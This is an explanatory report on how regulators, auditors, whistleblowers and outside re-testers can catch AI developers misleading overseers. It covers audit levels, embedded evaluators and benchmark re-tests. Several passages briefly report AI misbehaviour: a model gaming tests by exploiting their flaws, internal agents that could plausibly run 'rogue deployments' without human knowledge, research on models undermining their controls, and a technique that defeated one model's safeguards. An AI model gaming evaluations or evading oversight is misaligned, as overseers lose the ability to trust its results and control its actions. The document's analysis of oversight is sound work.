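For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveyed its members about 2,402 frauds they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. External audits exposed about 2%, although 83% of the organizations had their accounts audited by an outside firm. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds, around twelve times as many as external audits did.

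These figures are often cited in arguments for whistleblower laws, but they mostly describe crimes against the employer. In 90% of the cases someone had stolen or misused the organization's own assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Reporting a colleague's theft helps the employer, but an engineer who reports that the company has misled a regulator is accusing the employer, and the managers who receive the report may be the people responsible. External auditors also do not mainly look for petty theft. The frauds they found had a median loss of over $300,000, more than twice the median for frauds exposed by tips.

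The sample includes only cases that members chose to submit, so it omits frauds that no investigator worked on. It also can't show how many frauds audits prevented. ACFE found that organizations with surprise audits had losses roughly half as large as those without, and detected frauds sooner. This fits the case of PIP, whose auditors came when the company expected them. But organizations that pay for surprise audits probably take more care in other ways, and the survey does not separate the effect of that care from the effect of the audits.

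### What happens to whistleblowers

Tips depend on people who often face retaliation for giving them. Dyck and colleagues found that over a third of the employees who exposed frauds in their sample hid their identity. Of those whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowing with AI regulation in mind. Their cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from intelligence agencies, energy companies, banks and other older fields. They drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. They used the lists only to choose names, then spent one and a half to three hours on each case,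 reading interviews and press reports.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they exposed. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation; the record was clear in 17 cases and unclear in 3 more. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, and four people received death threats. Half first reported the problem inside the organization, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it. A company hiding a problem may therefore identify the whistleblower well before any regulator does.

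Only 13% sought anonymity. Beri and Baker doubt that this figure would hold for whistleblowers in general, since people become famous under their own names, and the share who hid their identity in the corporate fraud study was much higher. The lists also favor people whose reports led to action. They are unlikely to include someone whose tip a regulator ignored, and they can't include anyone who kept quiet for fear of dismissal. The retaliation figure could be too high or too low, because harsh treatment helps make a case famous but also frightens others into silence. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

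Thirty detailed histories are better for learning how whistleblowing unfolds than for estimating how often something happens. In at least 12, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. This suggests a new AI office would have to show results before many people trusted it. It would also take a lot of work to handle the reports. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people.

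### Do rewards bring people forward?

Financial incentives were present in 8 of Beri and Baker's 30 cases (27%), while at least 26 people seem to have acted partly on moral grounds. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that money matters little.

American health care gives a better test. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals that a company has cheated the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health-care companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often claim this reward, while most other employees can't. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in their sample, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries. By the time of the study, whistleblowers in three of the cases had received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

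The researchers found that a smaller share of lawsuits were weak in health care than in other industries, with weak lawsuits being those that courts dismissed or companies settled cheaply. This is evidence against the worry that rewards on this scale encourage false accusations. Health-care workers also still spoke up more after the researchers allowed for the industry's heavy regulation and for how closely employees work with senior managers. However, the comparison between industries includes only 27 employee whistleblowers in total, and some other feature of health care could explain part of the difference. The laboratory experiments that Beri and Baker cite also found that rewards increase reporting, but their results differ on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for coming forward.

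The evidence for trying rewards in AI is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount. Staff at leading developers are unusually well paid, and the field is small enough for a reputation as an informer to follow someone from company to company. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying whistleblowers more than the 10% to 30% of the penalty that the SEC offers, unless the penalties are very large.

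### How much several channels catch together

Regulators can hope that one channel will catch deception that another misses, but this is less likely to work if the channels fail for the same reasons.

Suppose three channels each catch 30% of deceptions. This figure is invented, though it is close to the one-third estimate for corporate fraud, and nobody has measured the rate for AI. If the channels work independently, each misses 70%, and the share that all three miss is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Together they catch about 66%. But if all three rely on data from the developer, and a falsehood that survives one check survives the others for the same reason, the second and third channels catch nothing new and the total stays at 30%.

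Real arrangements probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that in half of all deceptions the developer has rigged the underlying data so well that none of the three channels can detect the deception, and each channel independently catches 60% of the rest. Each channel still catches 30% of all deceptions. Together they catch 94% of the detectable half, or 47% of the total.

In the earlier example of the 99% safeguard figure, an auditor who received the older model, a regulator who read the company's summary and an incident team that relied on the company's account of which version was running could all be wrong together. Another check that relied on what the company provided would not help, but an independent one would, even if it were weak. If the three linked channels together catch 30% of cases, an independent re-test through ordinary customer accounts that catches 10% on its own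 would raise the total to 37%.

Channels can also catch more deception together than they would if they were independent. If each of the three caught an entirely different kind, they would catch 90% between them. One channel can also prompt another, which simple multiplication doesn't account for. Road tests of Volkswagen's cars, for example, led to official pressure and then to an employee's admission.

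### When a $1 million fine deters

A company that cares only about money won't deceive its overseer if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation. If detection channels catch 30% of deceptions, the expected fine is at most $300,000, and any deception worth more than that is profitable. Suppose an honest test report would delay a release, and avoiding the delay is worth $50 million to the developer. The table shows what each level of detection would achieve.

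| How the three channels fail | Share of deceptions caught | Largest gain that a $1 million fine deters | Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 66% | about $660,000 | $76 million |
| Together in half of all cases | 47% | about $470,000 | $107 million |
| Always together | 30% | $300,000 | $167 million |

Better detection more than doubles the expected fine, but a $1 million penalty can't deter a $50 million gain, because a company certain to be caught would still come out $49 million ahead. The revenue threshold for large frontier developers is $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine is less than one day's revenue for any company in that class.

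The table optimistically assumes that every exposed false statement leads to a fine. If the state could prove a violation in only half of the exposed cases, the first two figures in each row would effectively halve and the last would double. Taking back the gain as well as imposing a fine would reduce the extra fine needed to deter the $50 million deception, at 30% detection, from $167 million to $117 million.

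A company also risks more than fines. Dyck and colleagues, in the later study, use an estimate that a listed company loses 25% of its market value when a fraud becomes public. A company worth $100 billion would lose $25 billion, and even a small chance of that would outweigh a $50 million gain. But investors in those cases had learned that a company's profits were false, and they might care much less about a false safety test. Customers, government buyers and the company's own researchers might care more. Nobody has measured how any of these groups would react to proof that an AI developer had deceived its overseer.

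The people who decide whether to hide a bad result may also have different incentives from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date gains personally from hiding it, while the company pays the fine. The risk of dismissal or prosecution could deter that manager even if the fine were too small to matter to the company. In Gujarat, more honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants where the regulator was likely to threaten closure or cut off utilities, which suggests that the size of the penalty matters in practice.

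Small fines limit rewards for whistleblowers too. At the SEC's rates, an informant would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 from a $1 million penalty, which is little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company. Raising the percentage has a limit, because if the reward exceeded the fine, the company and a friendly informant could arrange a violation, report it and share the difference. Beri and Baker therefore recommend making penalties larger than the gain from breaking the law and paying the whistleblower a share of them.

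## Audits that AI developers arrange themselves

A court ordered the factories in Gujarat to hire auditors, but no American law in force requires AI developers to do the same. Outsiders who test a frontier model before its release therefore usually do so at the developer's invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the contracts between developers and assessors as one-off, confidential deals whose terms regulators and the public rarely see.

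### Who chooses, pays and publishes

OpenAI has published more about its terms for external testing than most developers, including contract excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all its assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. Assessors have tested early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and versions with fewer safeguards, and some have read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem.

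In return, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish anything about an unreleased model. Under the contract excerpts, confidential information includes the assessor's own work, the unreleased model's outputs and the contract's terms. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. METR and Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, have both published reports after such a review. OpenAI may never have blocked a damaging finding, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had, because the contract would forbid the assessor to tell them.

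The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how eight developers handled outside testing of models from 2025. It relied partly on the companies' own answers to a survey. For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba it found no mention of such testing. The other five had these terms:

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Version tested | Who controls publication |
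|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Early checkpoints and release candidates | OpenAI approves reports on unreleased versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | A preview version with safety filters off | Google's staff write the reports and do not name the assessors |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Included a version without safeguards | Assessors, after xAI's review and possible redaction |
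| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Pre-release snapshots | Assessors, after Anthropic's review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Included a version without safeguards | Assessors, once the model is out |

OpenAI had already begun using GPT-5 widely within the company when its assessors finished testing the model, while xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests came before such use. OpenAI also makes the final decision on what to include about the assessors' work in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. After release, anyone who tests the public version of an OpenAI model may publish the results without permission. In the invented 99% example, an assessor who had tested the earlier version would need OpenAI's approval to publish those results, but could test the version on sale through an ordinary account and publish what they found.

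The industry's own guidance leaves most of these choices with developers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes members bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and giving them only the minimum information necessary. Limiting access makes sense for security because every extra reader of a sensitive document could leak it. But the developer decides what is necessary, and assessors can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

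Developers can also influence how much of a model's ability a test reveals. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, and on how much computing power the tester uses. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised its limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt at a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59%. A developer could therefore, without falsifying any results, make a dangerous model look weak by giving assessors a low token limit and a poor harness.

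OpenAI's advice works against this trick. The company shares guidance with assessors on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and recommends that every report state the harness, budget and safeguards used. Readers could then judge whether a test was too easy. But because results depend on the test setup, an assessor and a developer can honestly get very different numbers, which makes deception harder to prove. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.

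### What invited assessors can find

Assessors can examine things that customers never see if the developer cooperates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence on how the companies controlled them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies could block publication of particular non-public evidence, but METR said they had no editorial control. The unflattering conclusion is some evidence that invited assessors don't just approve whatever they see.

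Confidential audits also let an auditor check material that would be dangerous to publish. A full description of a model's safeguards would help people trying to defeat them, and details of a company's security could help thieves steal the model. An auditor can read this material and tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusion. METR did something similar when it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

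The best argument for this kind of audit is probably that it can catch honest errors. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle problems, such as mistakes in running the test, biased scoring, or results that change when a question is slightly reworded. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what criminals could do with the files. Outside reviewers criticized the method, and OpenAI changed it and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Nobody has measured how common honest errors are compared with deception, but an audit that catches only errors could still prevent a lot of harm.

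### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do much more than most assessors do now. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep, secure access to non-public information. By this definition, a team that evaluates a model by sending it questions for two weeks hasn't audited the company.

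One argument for having auditors look at the whole company is that a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might confirm that the flagship product is safe and never hear about a riskier model that staff use internally.

To show how much a reader can rely on an audit, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | What auditors would catch | What they would miss | Rough cost |
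|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, sample logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
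| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

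Auditors at AAL-1 would probably confirm the false 99% claim, because they could test several versions of the model but would take the company's word for which one was on sale. At AAL-2, they would compare the statistical "signature" of the model they had tested with that of the model customers use, and notice the switch. They might also see the record of the decision to release. Auditors at AAL-3 can continuously read internal communications about safety, so they would be more likely to find the message in which a manager chose not to correct the report.

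AAL-4 is for a company that might also forge the records. Several audit teams would work without relying on each other's evidence, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for revealing computing the company had not accounted for. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control because they think governments may one day need to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

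Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level would reliably expose a developer determined to deceive, because AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if investment began soon.

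The dates and costs are loose estimates, and several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that could win audit contracts. But money is probably not the main obstacle, since even $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as a large frontier developer. The technology for the higher levels is not ready, and few people are qualified to use it. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people at specialized nonprofits and government institutes worked full-time evaluating frontier AI safety.

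### Evaluators inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to give assessors longer access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

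Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic equipment and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

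In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On November 16, the company signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot program appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI says the program fulfills its commitments under a White House accord.

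Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access. The team will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. The project is closer in length to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but it covers only one kind of risk, so the team would have little reason to check a figure like the 99% claim. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to learn roughly what Apollo could not examine. OpenAI's standard contract terms would have kept that information confidential.

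### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

An auditor can also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue for such reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They cite research showing that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit, and note that outsiders can spot lapses a company has overlooked. A compliance review does not assess the quality of the framework itself, so a company with weak rules could pass easily.

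Reviewers who interview staff might learn about deception that documents would not reveal. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but also list self-censorship as an obstacle. Both could easily happen in the same company. An engineer may welcome a private conversation with an outsider but say nothing if a manager sits in or the reviewer's notes go back to the company. Staff who know that reviewers will read their messages may also stop writing down their doubts, which would leave less evidence for later investigations.

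The reviews also take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, and they create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers outside firms of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of how often reviewers leak information.

The proposed audits range from thorough to superficial. In the most ambitious version, an accounting firm and technical experts examine documents, staff and systems every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays some releases until it complies in key areas. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads the company's public outputs and documents such as organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place and doesn't delay any release because of the findings. A developer with something to hide could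 choose the minimalist version and truthfully say that an independent firm had reviewed its compliance.

### What would make these audits harder to deceive

**Assignment by a third party.** If a regulator or an accreditation body assigned auditors, developers could not choose a lenient one or drop one that asked awkward questions. The body would need a list of qualified firms, which would be short. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's staff at roughly 15 to 20 in January 2026. If Apollo is still that size, at least 30% of its staff are on its six-person team at OpenAI. Developers would also have to show secrets to auditors they had not chosen, so the assigning body would need to check auditors' security as well as their skill.

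Paying auditors from a common fund like the one in Gujarat would remove their reason to soften a report in the hope of another contract. A levy of 0.2% on revenue of $500 million would cover a $1 million audit. But an AI assessor can fear losing access as much as losing a fee. METR, for example, says developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). The fund would work better if auditors also had a legal right to return.

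**Unannounced access.** Surprise visits would make it harder for a developer to tidy its records or prepare a safer version of the model for the auditor. For AI, an auditor could simply log in on a day of their choosing and test whatever model customers are using. Brundage and colleagues include regular surprise inspections only at AAL-4. Such visits would disrupt the developer's work and create a standing security risk, because someone outside the company would hold credentials that work at any time.

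An audit is more likely to catch false results if the auditor chooses which tests to repeat. Suppose a developer ran 40 safety tests and reported 4 of them falsely. If the developer picks 10 tests for the auditor to repeat, it can pick 10 that it reported truthfully. If the auditor picks 10 at random, the chance that all 4 false results are among the 30 tests left out is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%, so the auditor would find at least one false result about 70% of the time. Repeating 20 tests would raise that to about 95%.

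These figures are optimistic because they assume that repeating a test always exposes a false result, when even honest AI tests vary in their results. The developer could also leave an alarming test off the list, and the auditor would have to compare the list with the company's records of computer use to notice. Repeating tests takes computing power and time, and most assessors have only days or weeks.

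The same principle applies to the questions in a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided, and found one technique that defeated the safeguards for every request. If the safeguards had held, readers would not have known whether other requests would have got through.

**Interviews with staff.** A company can have good written procedures that its staff don't follow. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that document reviews have this weakness, because documents describe how a system is meant to work, not how it performs in practice. Interviews could show whether staff follow the procedures, provided that the auditor chooses whom to speak to, managers stay out of the room, and the report doesn't identify anyone. Anonymity is hard to protect when only three or four people worked on a test. Interviews also take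 staff away from their work, which may include fixing the problems the auditor is asking about.

If auditors could publish without the developer's approval, the developer could not suppress a finding or replace it with a milder summary. An unlimited right to publish would be risky, though, because a report on biological weapons tests might contain dangerous information, and auditors make mistakes. A reasonable compromise would let the developer correct factual errors and remove a few defined kinds of sensitive material, while the auditor says what kind of material was removed and whether removing it was justified. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

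### What laws and agreements require

The EU's code of practice requires the most access for evaluators. As the Future of Life Institute summarizes it, a company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators assess its models for systemic risk. The code exempts a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and a company that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get enough time, computing power and information, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyze their questions and the model's answers without permission, which should stop it from training the model to pass the same test next time. But the company chooses the evaluator, and signing is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta had not signed.

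Illinois has passed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it became law in July 2026 and that the audits start in 2028. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release and how the company keeps its records, but it is poorly suited to a figure like the 99% claim, because an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

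At the federal level, the main commitment so far is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that reflects Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that it asks for:

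- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behavior
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The board committee could be useful because it would let an auditor take evidence of deception to people who outrank the managers responsible. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

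The federal government also tests some models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers don't pay government testers, so these testers are less vulnerable to pressure than private assessors. But in August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House would keep its framework for vetting models confidential. The public therefore won't know what an approved model had to do to pass.

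The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan congressional bill from July 2026, would set stronger rules by licensing Independent Verification Organizations. These bodies would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, which a compliance review does not do. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They expect it to create a market for verification and draw experts out of the AI companies, which could ease the shortage of auditors. But the market could also repeat the problem seen in Gujarat if developers were free to hire the most lenient licensed firm.

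*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations under a new Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators might again lack a fixed measure to test against. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, giving the regulator the kind of leverage that CARB had over Volkswagen. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the bills had become law by December 4, 2026.

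## Outsiders re-testing models and checking published claims

Anyone who can open an account with an AI company can re-test the model it sells, without an invitation or a prior agreement about what to publish. The West Virginia team measured emissions from Volkswagen's diesels on the road in much the same way. Re-testing works well for claims about what a released model can do, but less well for claims about safeguards or conduct inside the company. Outsiders sometimes learn more about those by comparing the developer's own documents.

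### How to repeat a developer's test

Suppose a developer reports that its new model answers 85% of the questions in a science test correctly. A team that wants to check the figure would:

1. buy access as an ordinary customer, and record the date and the exact version of the model
2. fix the prompts, the tools the model may use and the time it may spend reasoning
3. fix the scoring rule, including how to count a refusal
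4. run the whole test several times and take the average
5. compare the average with the developer's figure, allowing for chance

The team should buy access anonymously so that the developer can't treat its account differently. It should also choose the settings before it sees any results, because critics, like developers, can be tempted to keep adjusting them until they get the answer they expect.

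Customers can't always copy the developer's setup. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it was still preparing to offer the model through its API, which lets customers' software send requests directly to a model. Outside testers at first had to use OpenAI's own coding product, with its built-in instructions and tools.

### Why honest results differ

Suppose a model taking a 200-question test always gets 140 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has a 60% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Its average score will be 140 + 24 = 164, or 82%. The standard deviation of a single run is √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), about 3.1 questions or 1.5 percentage points. The developer could therefore honestly report 83.5% from one run, and the re-testers could get 80.5% from another. Two single runs would differ by at least that much about one time in five. If each side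 averaged 16 runs, a gap of 3 points would almost never arise by chance.

Repeating the test would not remove a gap caused by different settings. Suppose the developer has the model answer each question 65 times and scores only the most common answer, a method called majority voting. The model would then get about 38 of the 40 uncertain questions right and score 89%. Re-testers who score the model's first answer would keep getting about 82%. Both figures are accurate, but someone who read only the 89% would expect too much of the model in ordinary use.

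Scoring rules can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts a simulated cyberattack as a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of passing under this rule (1 − 0.9^16), but a 10% chance if a re-tester runs it once. OpenAI stated the rule, so a careful reader can allow for it.

A developer could also run the 200-question test ten times and publish only the best result. In the example, that would raise the expected published score from 82% to about 84.4%, and every answer behind it would be genuine. A re-test with enough runs would reveal the gap, but it couldn't show whether the developer had picked the best of several runs or had run the test once and been lucky.

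### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested one leading model from each of eight companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice science questions. It compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
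| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare and found no sign that companies had used majority voting to raise their scores. This is good evidence that leading developers did not make up their GPQA results.

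The comparison could easily have missed a small exaggeration, though. Epoch's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high before the difference counted as significant. Much of that margin probably allows for the 198 questions being only a sample of all possible questions. But if both scores came from the same 198 questions, an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected them equally, so Epoch could have used a narrower margin.

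Mistral did not publish a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. If gaps were equally likely in either direction, at least six of the seven developer scores would be higher about 6% of the time. The pattern could be due to chance or to developers knowing how to get the best results from their own models.

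Repeating a public test also can't reveal that a model learned the answers in training, because the developer and the re-testers would both get the inflated score. To detect this, re-testers would need new questions of the same difficulty. Epoch acknowledges that its results may not hold for other tests, and GPQA covers scientific knowledge, so agreement on it is weak evidence about whether companies report safety tests honestly.

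### Disputes over published scores

Chatbot Arena, a website run by the company LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, which puzzled users who had tried it and preferred models ranked below it. Meta may have entered a slightly different version from the one users could get, which would explain the mismatch, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

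Meta's launch material had described the Arena entry as "optimized for conversationality", so the company had not hidden the difference. But most people who saw the ranking would have assumed it applied to the model they could download, a mistake like the one in the 99% safeguard example.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had a wider problem. They examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many unnamed variants on the site and make public only the best-scoring one. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

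To measure how much this strategy could benefit from luck, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A company that could pick the higher score would gain several places.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could test variants privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that picking the best variant gives users a better model. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model, which were 17 points apart, were within each other's margins of error of about 20 points either way. LMArena is right that this gap shows nothing more than chance. But a company that tests 27 variants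 can benefit from chance by picking the highest score, which a company that tests only one can't do.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation's result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' assumption about how much variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would fall toward zero as people voted on the released model. With an 11-point advantage, a model would win 51.6% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent. That difference matters for a model's ranking, but hardly matters to a user.

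Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score permanently, which would have ended selective reporting.

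The gap was much larger for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% in December 2024. On April 18, 2025, two days after o3 went on sale, Epoch published a score of about 10% for the released model, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 15 points. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test used 290. With those sample sizes, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points, and the gap is about four times that. The two tests probably differed in the model as well as the problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public o3 was "a different model" and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s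 o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, who said the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use.

OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to Epoch's, and both scores may well have been accurate. But the 25% score was for a system that customers never received. Epoch revealed the discrepancy within two days because it had a test ready and could buy access immediately.

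Epoch was not a complete outsider either, because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. The funding became public only when OpenAI announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open about this. It still published the lower result four months later, but readers in December had no chance to consider the funding before they judged the announcement.

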